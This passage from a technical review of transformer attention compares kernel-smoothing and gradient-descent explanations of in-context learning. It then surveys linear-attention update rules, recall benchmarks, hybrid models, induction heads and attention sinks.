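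For functions of smoothness $\alpha$ in $d$ dimensions, the error is at most of the order of

$$N^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{N\log N}{n}+\frac{N^2\log N}{T}.$$

The first term comes from using only $N$ basis functions, the second from estimating their coefficients with $n$ examples, and the third from learning the network on $T$ tasks. For $\alpha=2$, $d=2$ and 1,000 examples, the best $N$ is about 10. With 10,000 training tasks, each term is then about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result matches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. Since the weights can be negative, the method can exploit smoothness beyond two derivatives, which no average with a positive window can do.

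The theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training tasks, and that the network cannot change its features when it sees a prompt. Kim and colleagues show that these fixed features make the method worse than the best possible estimator for functions that are rough in some places and smooth in others.

### One linear layer as a gradient step

The rival explanation starts from ordinary linear regression. Suppose we predict $y$ by $Wx$ and measure the error by

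$$L(W)=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|Wx_i-y_i|^2,\qquad \nabla L(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

Starting from $W=0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W_1=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^{\top},\qquad W_1x=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i\cdot x)\,y_i .$$

The last expression is linear attention without a denominator, with the $x_i$ as keys, the $y_i$ as values and $x$ as the query. The matrix $W_1$ is the layer's fast-weight state, up to a constant. The prediction is also an unnormalised kernel average, with the dot product as its kernel. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) point out both interpretations in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, and add that if a feed-forward network first maps $x$ to $m(x)$, the kernel becomes $m(x)\cdot m(x')$. Because both interpretations describe the same computation, no experiment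 on a single layer of this kind can tell a gradient step from kernel smoothing.

The two explanations lead to different predictions in models with more layers. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer also subtracts the current prediction from every example's response, so the next layer works on the remaining errors. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line $y=2x$, and a learning rate of 0.2, the slope after the first three layers is 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. The predictions for the query 3 are therefore 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6, whereas a Nadaraya–Watson estimate cannot exceed 4, the largest response in the prompt.

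Training does find the gradient step in the simplest case. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on linear regression data, the weights with the lowest loss for one layer of linear attention implement exactly one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on tasks with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, and its weight matrices matched the construction after rescaling. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way.

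Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. They closely matched a variant that also shrinks the inputs along their most spread-out directions between steps, which speeds up convergence. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) treats each layer of an ordinary transformer as one step of an iterative method and concludes that the error falls faster with depth than plain gradient descent allows, at the rate of methods that use the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent therefore only approximately describes what these networks do.

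The type of attention also matters. A single softmax head could not match one gradient step on linear tasks. For small scores, softmax weights are roughly proportional to one plus the score, and the "one" adds the average of all the responses to the output. Two softmax heads did much better because the second learned to subtract this average. Softmax attention is therefore better suited to smoothing and linear attention to gradient descent on a linear model, so part of the disagreement between the two explanations comes from researchers' choices of models and tasks.

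### Gradient descent on a function

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) joins the two explanations. Instead of a matrix $W$, the quantity that changes is a whole function $f$ in the Hilbert space of a positive-definite kernel $k$. One gradient step on the squared error is

$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,k(x_i,x).$$

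If $f_0=0$, the first step gives $\eta\sum_iy_i\,k(x_i,x)$, which is unnormalised kernel smoothing. With the dot product as $k$, this is the linear case above. Later steps smooth the remaining errors, and one attention layer can perform one step.

In the three-point example, with the Gaussian kernel and $\eta=0.5$, the prediction at $x=1$ is 1.27, 1.57 and 1.68 after one, two and three steps. It approaches 2, the response observed there. If the learning rate is small enough and the process isn't stopped early, the final function passes through every example. Statisticians call this method kernel least squares, or kernel ridge regression when a penalty keeps it from fitting the data exactly. Many authors also call it "kernel regression", although it is not the Nadaraya–Watson estimator and its weights can be negative.

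The 2023 paper proves that the steps converge to the best possible predictor if the attention kernel matches the distribution that produced the responses. Collins and colleagues object that the proof does not cover softmax attention, whose normalised weights are not a positive-definite kernel. They add that in this account training learns only the distribution of the inputs, while the fixed kernel must already suit the responses.

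*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses kernels in a third way, replacing the transformer with kernel ridge regression. The regression treats each whole prompt as one data point and compares a new prompt with the training prompts, whereas the other accounts compare a query with the examples in its own prompt. This method can do in-context linear regression, so success at such tasks is not evidence that a model smooths over the examples in its prompt, or even that it has learned features.

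### Queries on which the methods disagree

Telling the methods apart requires queries where their predictions differ. The table uses the same three observations, (0, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. The two gradient methods run until they converge.

| Test | Nadaraya–Watson | Kernel least squares | Linear least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
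| Query 1, with (0, 0) shown twice | 1.08 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Query 10 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 14.00 |

Repeating an example changes a kernel average but not a fit that already passes through that example. Far from the data, the kernel average predicts the response of the nearest example, the prediction of kernel least squares goes to zero, and the linear fit continues along its line. Doubling all the responses doubles every prediction, so it would not distinguish the methods. Depth could, because a smoother needs only one averaging layer once the features are computed, while gradient descent should improve the prediction with each layer.

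The tests by von Oswald and colleagues on enlarged inputs belong to this type, but they used small networks trained on synthetic regression.

### Evidence from GPT-J

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (2023), Han, Wang and colleagues looked for kernel averages in GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters that is now several generations old. The model was trained on general text rather than regression tasks.

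Han and colleagues first prove a theorem about ideal prediction, assuming that text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits each token. As the number of examples in the prompt grows, the Bayesian prediction of the label approaches a kernel-weighted average of the example labels, up to an error that depends on how far the task differs from the training text. The kernel is an inner product, so it can be negative, and the proof divides the sum by $n$ instead of by the total weight. They describe the match with softmax attention as a loose analogy.

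They tested the analogy on GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each. For every head, they took its largest attention weight on each example as that example's kernel weight, added up the weights for each label, and predicted the label with the highest total. On SST-2, the film-review task, the best head's predictions matched GPT-J's own answers 89.2% of the time and the correct labels 86.4% of the time. The heads that did well were concentrated in layers 16 to 21.

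The two predictors would often agree even if their errors were independent, because both are usually right. Han and colleagues give GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 as 89.6% in the text and 80.5% in a table, which would lead to about 79% and 72% agreement, respectively. The head's vote agrees with GPT-J more often than that, but the head was chosen from 448 because it scored highest on this same measure.

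The next table extends the comparison to other tasks. "Sentence encoder" means kernel regression on sentence vectors from a separate model, using the better of two such models.

| Task | Best head agrees with GPT-J (%) | GPT-J correct (%) | Head's vote correct (%) | Sentence encoder correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.4 | 80.5 | 78.9 | 52.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 83.6 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 50.2 |
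| Hateful tweets | 76.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Ironic tweets | 73.2 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 49.1 |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 59.7 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 62.8 | 38.3 | 97.4 | 32.5 |

The tweet tasks are the most informative because GPT-J did little better than guessing on them. A head's vote still predicted the model's answer about three times in four, so both being right cannot explain the agreement. Both might be biased toward the most common label in the prompt. Comparing the heads with an unweighted vote would show how much the attention weights add.

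The figures in the MNLI row are inconsistent. If one predictor is correct on 97.4% of cases and the other on 38.3%, they can agree on at most 40.9%, not the reported 62.8%. The figures must come from different heads or different data, or contain an error.

Han and colleagues also found that much of the heads' attention on the examples falls on their label tokens. A simple linear fit could recover the label from the values at those tokens, and it could recover from the keys what GPT-J would predict after reading the example alone. Heads whose votes matched the model's output also tended to give more weight to examples for which GPT-J made similar predictions, though the correlations were not high. These results are consistent with a kernel average, but they are correlational. Showing that the heads' votes cause the answer would require disabling those heads or changing their weights, then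 checking whether the answer changes as the formula predicts.

Kernel averaging is consistent with some earlier findings. Choosing examples similar to the query helps, much as a narrower bandwidth reduces bias, and replacing the labels with unfamiliar ones hurts, because the output is a weighted average of the labels. Han and colleagues concede that their account does not explain why the order of the examples matters or why models tolerate random labels.

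Evidence on other language models is less direct. Shen and colleagues fed five sentences to GPT-2, sorted one head's attention weights from largest to smallest, and saw a kernel-like curve. Sorting any set of weights produces a falling curve, so this is not evidence of kernel regression.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses numerical functions, which suit the tests above better than class labels do. Its baseline is Gaussian-process regression, which treats the unknown function as a random draw with a given kernel. The mean prediction of this method is the same as that of kernel ridge regression. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn, and with enough examples the models often came close to the baseline. This shows that language models can learn functions well from a prompt, but not how they do it, since any efficient learner would approach the baseline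 on functions drawn from a Gaussian process. To distinguish smoothing from gradient descent, one would have to compare individual predictions, for example when examples are repeated or the query is far from the data, and intervene on the layers that produce them.

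## What do language models lose with linear attention, and what restores it?

With linear attention, a language model mainly loses the ability to retrieve a specific item from its context. On ordinary text, better rules for updating the state, such as the delta rule, forget gates and least squares, have nearly closed the gap to softmax. Each rule improves a regression that the layer performs on the key–value pairs it has read so far. In published comparisons, none of them fully restores recall, so the large models that use linear attention also keep some softmax layers.

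### Flat weights and poor recall

Early language models with linear attention had perplexities 4 to 6 points higher than softmax models on WikiText-103, about the gap between transformers with 125 million and 255 million parameters. To find the cause, *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) tested small models on associative recall. The input lists key–value pairs and ends with one of the keys, and the model must produce that key's value. Softmax attention was right every time, while the linear attentions elu + 1, Performer and cosFormer were right 17% of the time.

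Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues traced the failure to two properties of softmax weights that these methods lack. The first is concentration. The weights of the linear attentions had much higher entropy than those of softmax. To test whether this caused the failure, they applied the feature map $\exp(tx)$ to each entry. The model failed the task with $t=1$, which gave spread-out weights, and solved it with $t=2$, which gave concentrated ones. Since only the sharpness changed, this is better evidence than a correlation across different methods.

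The second property is monotonicity, meaning that a larger dot product always gives a larger weight. The elu + 1 map violates it. For the query (1, 0), the key (1, −3) has a dot product of 1 and the key (0.5, 3) has a dot product of 0.5. Softmax at temperature 1 gives them normalized weights of 0.62 and 0.38, while elu + 1 gives 0.37 and 0.63, because the second key's entry of 3 raises its weight even though the query's matching entry is 0.

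Monotonicity matters most when someone converts a trained softmax model, whose queries and keys already encode importance as a large dot product. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues replaced the attention in a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical (the CoLA task), then trained the model further. The CoLA score is 100 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for chance.

| Attention | Associative recall, accuracy (%) | Converted BERT, CoLA score |
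|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100 | 58.8 (original) |
| elu + 1 | 17 | 28.1 |
| Performer | 17 | 24.7 |
| cosFormer | 17 | 39.9 |
| exp(2x) on each entry | solved | 50.0 |
| Second-degree polynomial | 100 | 58.4 |
| Hedgehog | 100 | 59.2 |

The $\exp(2x)$ map shows that concentration is enough for the recall task but not for a full conversion.

### Imitating the softmax weights

The polynomial in the table approximates the exponential by the first terms of its Taylor series. The approximation works because the trained scores stay in a range where it rises with the dot product. But it needs $1+d+d^2$ features, or 4,161 for 64-dimensional keys.

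Hedgehog replaces the polynomial with a small learned map that has only $d$ features:

$$\varphi(x)=\exp(W^{\top}x+b),$$

with the exponential applied to each entry. Every head has its own $W$ and $b$ and uses them for both queries and keys. To convert a trained model, one first adjusts the maps to imitate the old attention. If $w_j$ are the softmax weights for a query and $\hat w_j$ the weights from the feature map, training minimises $-\sum_jw_j\log\hat w_j$, which is smallest when the two sets of weights are equal. Then one trains the whole model on its task.

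In 2024 this was a large improvement. Converted BERT models kept an average of 99.3% of their original scores on eight language tasks. A 125-million-parameter model trained from scratch on WikiText-103 reached a perplexity of 20.8, compared with 25.6 for elu + 1 and 18.6 for softmax. A converted GPT-2 reached 16.7 after fine-tuning on the same text, compared with 15.8 for the softmax version.

The Hedgehog paper's abstract reports that Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, converted to linear attention, gained 28.1 points on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. That gain includes the effect of fine-tuning, because the baseline is a softmax model that scored 19.3 with no training on the task. With the same fine-tuning, softmax scored 51.1 and Hedgehog scored 47.4.

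Later work improved the conversion itself. Nishikawa and colleagues let the number of features vary by layer, from 28 to 182 in GPT-2, with an average of 64. After fine-tuning on seven question-answering tasks, their best converted model averaged 42.2% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for the original and 39.5% for Performer. But these tests poorly separate good conversions from bad ones. On one task with two answer choices, the original GPT-2 scored 51%, which is close to chance, so damaging its attention layers could barely lower the score. None of the experiments with Hedgehog or its successor measures recall from a long text, where a fixed-size state cannot store everything, however well its weights imitate softmax.

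### The delta rule

Other researchers stopped imitating softmax and changed how the layer writes to its state. Without a denominator, plain linear attention adds $v_tk_t^{\top}$ to its state $W$ at every token and answers a query with $Wq$. If the state is to return $v_t$ for the key $k_t$, then $Wk_t$ should equal $v_t$. We can measure the failure by a squared error and compute its gradient:

$$L_t(W)=\tfrac12|v_t-Wk_t|^2,\qquad \nabla L_t(W)=-(v_t-Wk_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

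One gradient step of size $\beta_t$, starting from the current state, gives the *delta rule*:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The layer first reads the state's prediction for the new key, then writes only the difference between the new value and that prediction. Widrow and Hoff published this rule in 1960, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber brought it to linear attention in 2021. Models that use it are called DeltaNets. The plain update is also a gradient step, but on the loss $-v_t\cdot(Wk_t)$, whose gradient does not depend on the current prediction, so the update writes the full value even when the state already returns it.

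In a DeltaNet, the step size $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. When the key has length 1 and $\beta_t=1$, the updated state $W$ maps $k_t$ exactly to $v_t$, and no smaller change to $W$ would achieve this.

Suppose the layer reads the key (1, 0) with value 10 and then the key (0.6, 0.8) with value 20. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The plain update gives

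$$W=10\,(1,0)+20\,(0.6,0.8)=(22,16).$$

Reading the two keys returns 22 and 26 instead of 10 and 20, because each reading picks up 0.6 of the other value. Under the delta rule with $\beta=1$, the state after the first pair is (10, 0), which predicts 6 for the second key. The error is 14, so

$$W=(10,0)+14\,(0.6,0.8)=(18.4,11.2).$$

The second key now returns exactly 20, but the first returns 18.4 instead of 10. Storing the second pair still changed what the first key returns, though by less than with the plain update. Reading both pairs again would cut the error on the first key from 8.4 to about 3.0, and further passes would shrink it toward zero, but the layer reads the text only once.

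The delta rule helps most when a key appears again with a new value. If the key (1, 0) first has value 10 and later 30, plain linear attention returns their sum, 40, while the delta rule returns the newer value, 30.

For three years few researchers used DeltaNets, because the correction at each token depends on the previous state, and the original training code had to process tokens one after another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed this obstacle in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* by writing the state as a sum $\sum_iu_ik_i^{\top}$, in which the correction $u_i=\beta_i(v_i-W_{i-1}k_i)$ replaces each value $v_i$. In the example, the corrections are 10 and 14. Within a block of 64 or 128 tokens, the corrections can be computed from the dot products between keys by solving one triangular system of equations, which graphics processors do quickly.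 The state then passes from one block to the next.

### Forget gates and exact least squares

The delta rule changes what the state returns for keys that overlap with the new one, but it has no way to clear the state when the topic changes. A *forget gate*, which is a decay factor $\alpha_t$ computed from the current token, can do so. Mamba2, a widely used recurrent model, is linear attention with such a gate. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two mechanisms in Gated DeltaNet:

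$$W_t=\alpha_t\,W_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}.$$

With $\alpha_t=1$ this is the delta rule, and with $\alpha_t$ near 0 it erases almost everything before writing.

Least squares goes further by finding the matrix that fits all the pairs at once. Besides the plain sum $G=\sum_iv_ik_i^{\top}$, the layer needs the matrix $H=\sum_ik_ik_i^{\top}$, which is the covariance of the keys up to scale when their mean is zero. The best linear map is then $GH^{-1}$. In the example,

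$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\-0.75&2.125\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying the plain state (22, 16) by $H^{-1}$ gives (10, 17.5), which returns both values exactly.

| Update | Final state | Reading for the first key (stored: 10) | Reading for the second key (stored: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | (22, 16) | 22 | 26 |
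| With a forget gate, α = 0.5 | (17, 16) | 17 | 23 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (18.4, 11.2) | 18.4 | 20 |
| Gated delta rule, α = 0.5, β = 1 | (15.2, 13.6) | 15.2 | 20 |
| Least squares | (10, 17.5) | 10 | 20 |

The gated readings for the first key are closer to 10 only by accident. In the second row, only 5 of the 17 comes from the stored value, and the other 12 is interference. Gating makes room for new pairs by weakening old ones.

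*Test-time regression* (2025) organises these methods by how much weight the layer gives each earlier pair, what kind of function it fits, and how it fits that function.

| Layer | Weight of an earlier pair | Function | Fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One gradient step on all pairs, starting from zero |
| Gated linear attention, Mamba2 | Falls with age | Linear | One gradient step on all pairs, starting from zero |
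| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear | One gradient step per pair, in order |
| Gated DeltaNet | Equal, plus a penalty on large states | Linear | One gradient step per pair, in order |
| Least squares | Equal or falling with age | Linear | Exact |
| Softmax attention | Falls with distance from the query | Constant | Exact |

The softmax row applies to queries and keys of equal length. The gate in Gated DeltaNet corresponds to a penalty on the size of $W$ once the values are rescaled.

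The framework also shows why forgetting and least squares complement each other. In its paper, several layers with no trained parameters predict the next step of an artificial process that changes its behaviour a quarter of the way through 256 steps. Linear attention did worst, because the entries of the keys were correlated. Least squares with equal weights corrected for the correlation, but its error stayed high after the change because outdated pairs kept their full weight. Softmax attention adapted quickly, because the old keys were far from the new queries and received little weight.

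*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) combines exact least squares with forgetting. It keeps both $G$ and $H$ as gated running sums, and adds a fixed positive diagonal matrix to $H$ so that the result always has an inverse. The classical method, recursive least squares, stores the inverse and updates it at each token. It becomes numerically unstable when old data fade, and it is hard to run in parallel. An earlier version of the layer, built on recursive least squares, could not use forget gates and had about 23% higher perplexity.

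MesaNet instead solves the equations anew for each query using the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in repeated steps. Each step multiplies $H$ by a vector. This is a linear attention operation, so it can use existing fast code. With zero steps, the layer is gated linear attention. The models used 30 steps, each adding about as much arithmetic as a linear attention layer. A stopping rule cut the average to about 9 steps with no loss of accuracy.

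### How much recall comes back

A test by Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh shows that gates and the delta rule fix different failures. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and had to find one item hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of items found.

| Model | Pass-key in repeated filler | Number in essays | Long random identifier in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
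| Mamba2 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

Repeated filler contains little to store, so DeltaNet keeps the pass-key, while Mamba2's decay gradually erases it. Essays fill the state with other material, which DeltaNet cannot clear. Gated DeltaNet does best on both essay tests, but its score for retrieving numbers falls to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens, twice the length of its training texts.

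The differences shrink on real documents. On six tasks that require finding facts in a given text, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh measured an average accuracy of 37.0% for a softmax transformer, 30.6% for Gated DeltaNet, 29.8% for Mamba2 and 26.2% for DeltaNet. They think the improvement is smaller here because models of this size often make repetition errors, which have little to do with the update rule. On common-sense questions, Gated DeltaNet scored 55.3% and the transformer 52.3%.

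The best-controlled comparison comes from the MesaNet study. It compared billion-parameter models that differed only in the attention layer, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. It also included, as controls, softmax models that could attend only to the last 4 or the last 1,024 tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Tasks are labeled "long-range" if a wider window clearly helped and "local" if it hardly did.

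| Layer | Recall | Long-range reasoning | Local reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, full context | 52.3 | 45.5 | 51.6 |
| Softmax, last 1,024 tokens | 40.8 | 45.7 | 51.4 |
| Softmax, last 4 tokens | 11.9 | 31.2 | 49.6 |
| Gated linear attention | 39.6 | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| DeltaNet | 40.5 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5 | 44.8 | 50.8 |
| MesaNet | 41.8 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

The four linear layers differ by about 2 points on recall, and all of them are more than 10 points below softmax. This suggests that state size limits recall more than regression quality does. The local tasks, which include several standard benchmarks, hardly measure attention, since a model with a four-token window scores within two points of the full transformer. A linear model that matches softmax on these benchmarks may still be much worse at recall.

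Averaging perplexity over a whole text obscures a similar difference. Most of the recurrent models predicted the first 64 tokens better than the transformer, and MesaNet kept its advantage past 512 tokens. The transformer predicted later tokens better. MesaNet also beat the transformer at unscrambling words after 100 examples in the prompt, but not at translation.

### Why hybrids keep some softmax layers

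Softmax layers store every pair separately, so a few of them can recover much of the lost recall. Yang, Wang and colleagues replaced two layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet with softmax attention over the full text. The numbers below are accuracy in percent on tasks that require retrieving facts from web pages, reading passages and PDF documents.

| Model | Web pages | Reading passages | PDF documents |
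|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 66.6 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Gated linear attention | 52.4 | 37.4 | 22.3 |
| DeltaNet | 49.5 | 37.4 | 17.2 |
| DeltaNet, sliding-window softmax in every other layer | 53.3 | 43.3 | 22.3 |
| DeltaNet, two full softmax layers | 71.0 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

The hybrid with two full layers beat the transformer on all three tasks. DeltaNet did worse than gated linear attention on two of them, and Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to DeltaNet's state being half as large.

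Gated DeltaNet hybrids with sliding-window softmax layers averaged 39.0% and 40.1% on the six fact-finding tasks, above the transformer's 37.0%. But the window covered 2,000 tokens and the test inputs were cut to the same length, so the softmax layers could reach the whole text. These scores therefore don't show that the hybrids can recall something from outside the window.

It is less clear how many softmax layers a model needs. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared ratios of linear to softmax layers from 24:1 to 3:1, as well as purely linear models, all with 340 million parameters. On six question-answering benchmarks, the best ratio was 6:1 for DeltaNet and gated linear attention and 24:1 for RetNet, while Gated DeltaNet did best with no softmax layers. Each design's best average was between 43.6% and 44.2%. These results don't settle the ratio, because the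 differences are small and the tasks may require little recall.

### Linear attention in large models

Developers of large models have mostly chosen about three linear layers for every softmax layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the layouts of several hybrid models. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) uses about this ratio and ends with an additional softmax layer. Its linear layers follow a version of the gated delta rule, and its softmax layers store keys and values in compressed form. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one softmax layer. Zamba2 uses Mamba2 layers with occasional softmax attention. Its 1.2-billion-parameter version has attention in six of its 38 layer positions.

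In a hybrid with three linear-attention layers for every softmax layer, only a quarter of the layers have to store keys and values for every token. Moonshot's Kimi Team reported in 2025 that this reduced the storage by up to 75% and made generation up to six times as fast at a million tokens, with better results than a softmax model trained in the same way. The computation in the softmax layers still grows with the square of the text's length, so this growth still becomes a problem, but at longer lengths.

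MiniMax, another Chinese developer, mixed linear and softmax layers in its MiniMax-01 model but returned to softmax attention throughout in its M2 model of October 2025. The company said that its hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks but showed weaknesses at larger scale, in problems that require several linked steps of reasoning. It also said that the software for linear attention was less mature. The first reason fits the MesaNet study's finding that many standard benchmarks barely test a model's use of distant text.

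To address the software problem, Alibaba's Qwen team released optimised code for Gated DeltaNet layers in April 2026. In August it published a report on the design of a newer model, Qwen3.8-Next. *FlashQLA* (November 2026) deals with splitting one long text across several processors when a model uses Gated DeltaNet. In plain linear attention, each processor can sum its own pairs, and the sums can be added at the end. Splitting the text is harder under the delta rule because each correction depends on the state left by all the earlier tokens.

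## Which behaviours of transformers does the kernel view leave unexplained?

The kernel view does not explain where an attention layer's queries and keys come from, what the feed-forward layers store, or why training produces a particular circuit. It describes how the layer averages stored values once it has queries and keys. This covers how an induction head, a circuit that continues repeated patterns, weighs earlier contexts. It also gives a reason for attention sinks, where a model puts much of its weight on an uninformative first token. Classical smoothing theory also assumes independent observations of one fixed function, and text does not meet this assumption. A 2026 theorem drops part of it.

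### Induction heads

An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the head makes "Curie" more likely as the next token. In a standard transformer, this takes two layers of attention.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied such heads on random sequences in which each token depends only on the $k$ tokens before it. They draw new transition probabilities for every sequence, so a model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. In the two-layer transformer they construct, the first layer has $k$ heads whose scores depend only on relative position. One head copies the previous token, the next copies the token before that, and so on, so each position ends up holding its own token and the $k$ tokens before it. The second layer has one head.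 It compares the last $k$ tokens of the sequence, $x_{T-k+1},\dots,x_T$, with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position $s$, and gives the token at $s$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k}\beta_r\,\mathbf 1[x_{T-r+1}=x_{s-r}]\Big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise.

If every $\beta_r$ equals the same number $\beta$, this is exactly a Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson estimator whose observed points are past contexts and whose responses are the tokens that followed them. Each context can be written as $k$ stacked one-hot vectors. All contexts then have the same norm, so the extra weight that softmax gives to keys with large norms cancels. The squared distance between two contexts is twice the number of places where they differ, so the squared bandwidth is $1/\beta$.

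For example, in the sequence "a b c d b e a b", with the alphabet a to f and $k=2$, the current context is "a b". The letter c followed the same context earlier, e followed "d b", which matches only in the most recent letter, and the other four candidates followed contexts that match in neither letter.

| Setting | c | e | b | f (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |
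| β = 2 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0 |
| β = 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| β = 2, with a start token of weight 12 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With a large $\beta$, only exact matches count, while with a small one, partial matches count too. The last row adds a start-of-sequence token whose value is spread evenly over the alphabet. This adds 2 to every letter's total, so letters that have not yet appeared get some probability. Statisticians call such additions pseudo-counts.

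The choice of $\beta$ trades bias against variance. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the $\beta$ at which partial matches add, on average, as much as a chosen pseudo-count. For an alphabet of five letters, $k=2$ and a pseudo-count of 1, the rule gives $\beta\approx2.0$ for a sequence of 64 tokens and 4.4 for 1,000 tokens. The window therefore narrows as data accumulate, as in ordinary kernel regression.

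Trained models behaved as the construction predicts. On sequences without a start token, they spread weight over partial matches and came close to the best possible predictor, while exact matching did badly on short sequences. In a harder version of the task, where contexts that share their most recent letter tend to have similar continuations, the trained models gave a match on that letter more weight than a match on the older one. The construction, with only two trainable numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, predicted as well as the fully trained transformers. This is much stronger evidence for kernel averaging than the correlations found in GPT-J, but it comes from two-layer models with a five-letter vocabulary.

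The kernel view takes the contexts as given, but in a transformer the first layer has to assemble them. It also leaves out the step from the attention head's output to the model's prediction. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, a 2026 paper on statistical induction heads, points out that the head outputs estimated probabilities, while the model's final softmax needs their logarithms. A feed-forward block after the two attention layers can make this conversion.

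The smoothing formula does not explain why the circuit forms during training or how long that takes. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove for a simplified transformer and task that the parameters stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the context length.

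A defender of the kernel view can reply that matching is a separate problem from building the features to match on. Memory Mosaics support this reply, since they pair each context with what came next and complete a repeated pattern in one layer. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) makes the features part of the estimator. Its generalised induction head predicts that the next token will resemble earlier tokens whose "parents", the tokens they depend on, are similar to its own. It compares the parents through a learned feature, so its predictions depend heavily on the choice of feature.

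### Attention sinks

In many language models, most heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in the base version of Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one on random tokens.

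A smoother should favour observations that resemble the query, so the first token's high score looks like a failure of the kernel view. The token scores high because its key has nearly the same direction as most queries. The extra weight that softmax gives long keys is not the cause, because the first token's key in this model is shorter than average. The token's value is also short, so it adds little to the output.

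The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a common explanation. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. This fits the kernel account of normalisation, in which dividing by the density estimate removes the information about whether any key was close. A sink can put some of that information back. Suppose an extra key has the fixed score $b$ and a value of zero, and let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the other keys. Each ordinary weight $w_i$ then becomes

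$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{Z+e^{b}}=w_i\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^{b}}=w_i\cdot\sigma(\log Z-b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this identity. The sink leaves the relative weights of the other tokens unchanged and multiplies the whole output by a gate that is close to zero when $Z$ is small.

The gate tracks density only among queries of the same length. In the earlier example with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), a sink with $b=0$ multiplies the output by 0.77 for the query (0.5, 0.5) and by 0.013 for (−5, −5), which points away from both keys. But it multiplies the output by 0.997 for (5, 5), where the density is far lower than at (0.5, 0.5), because $Z$ grows with the length of a query that points towards the keys.

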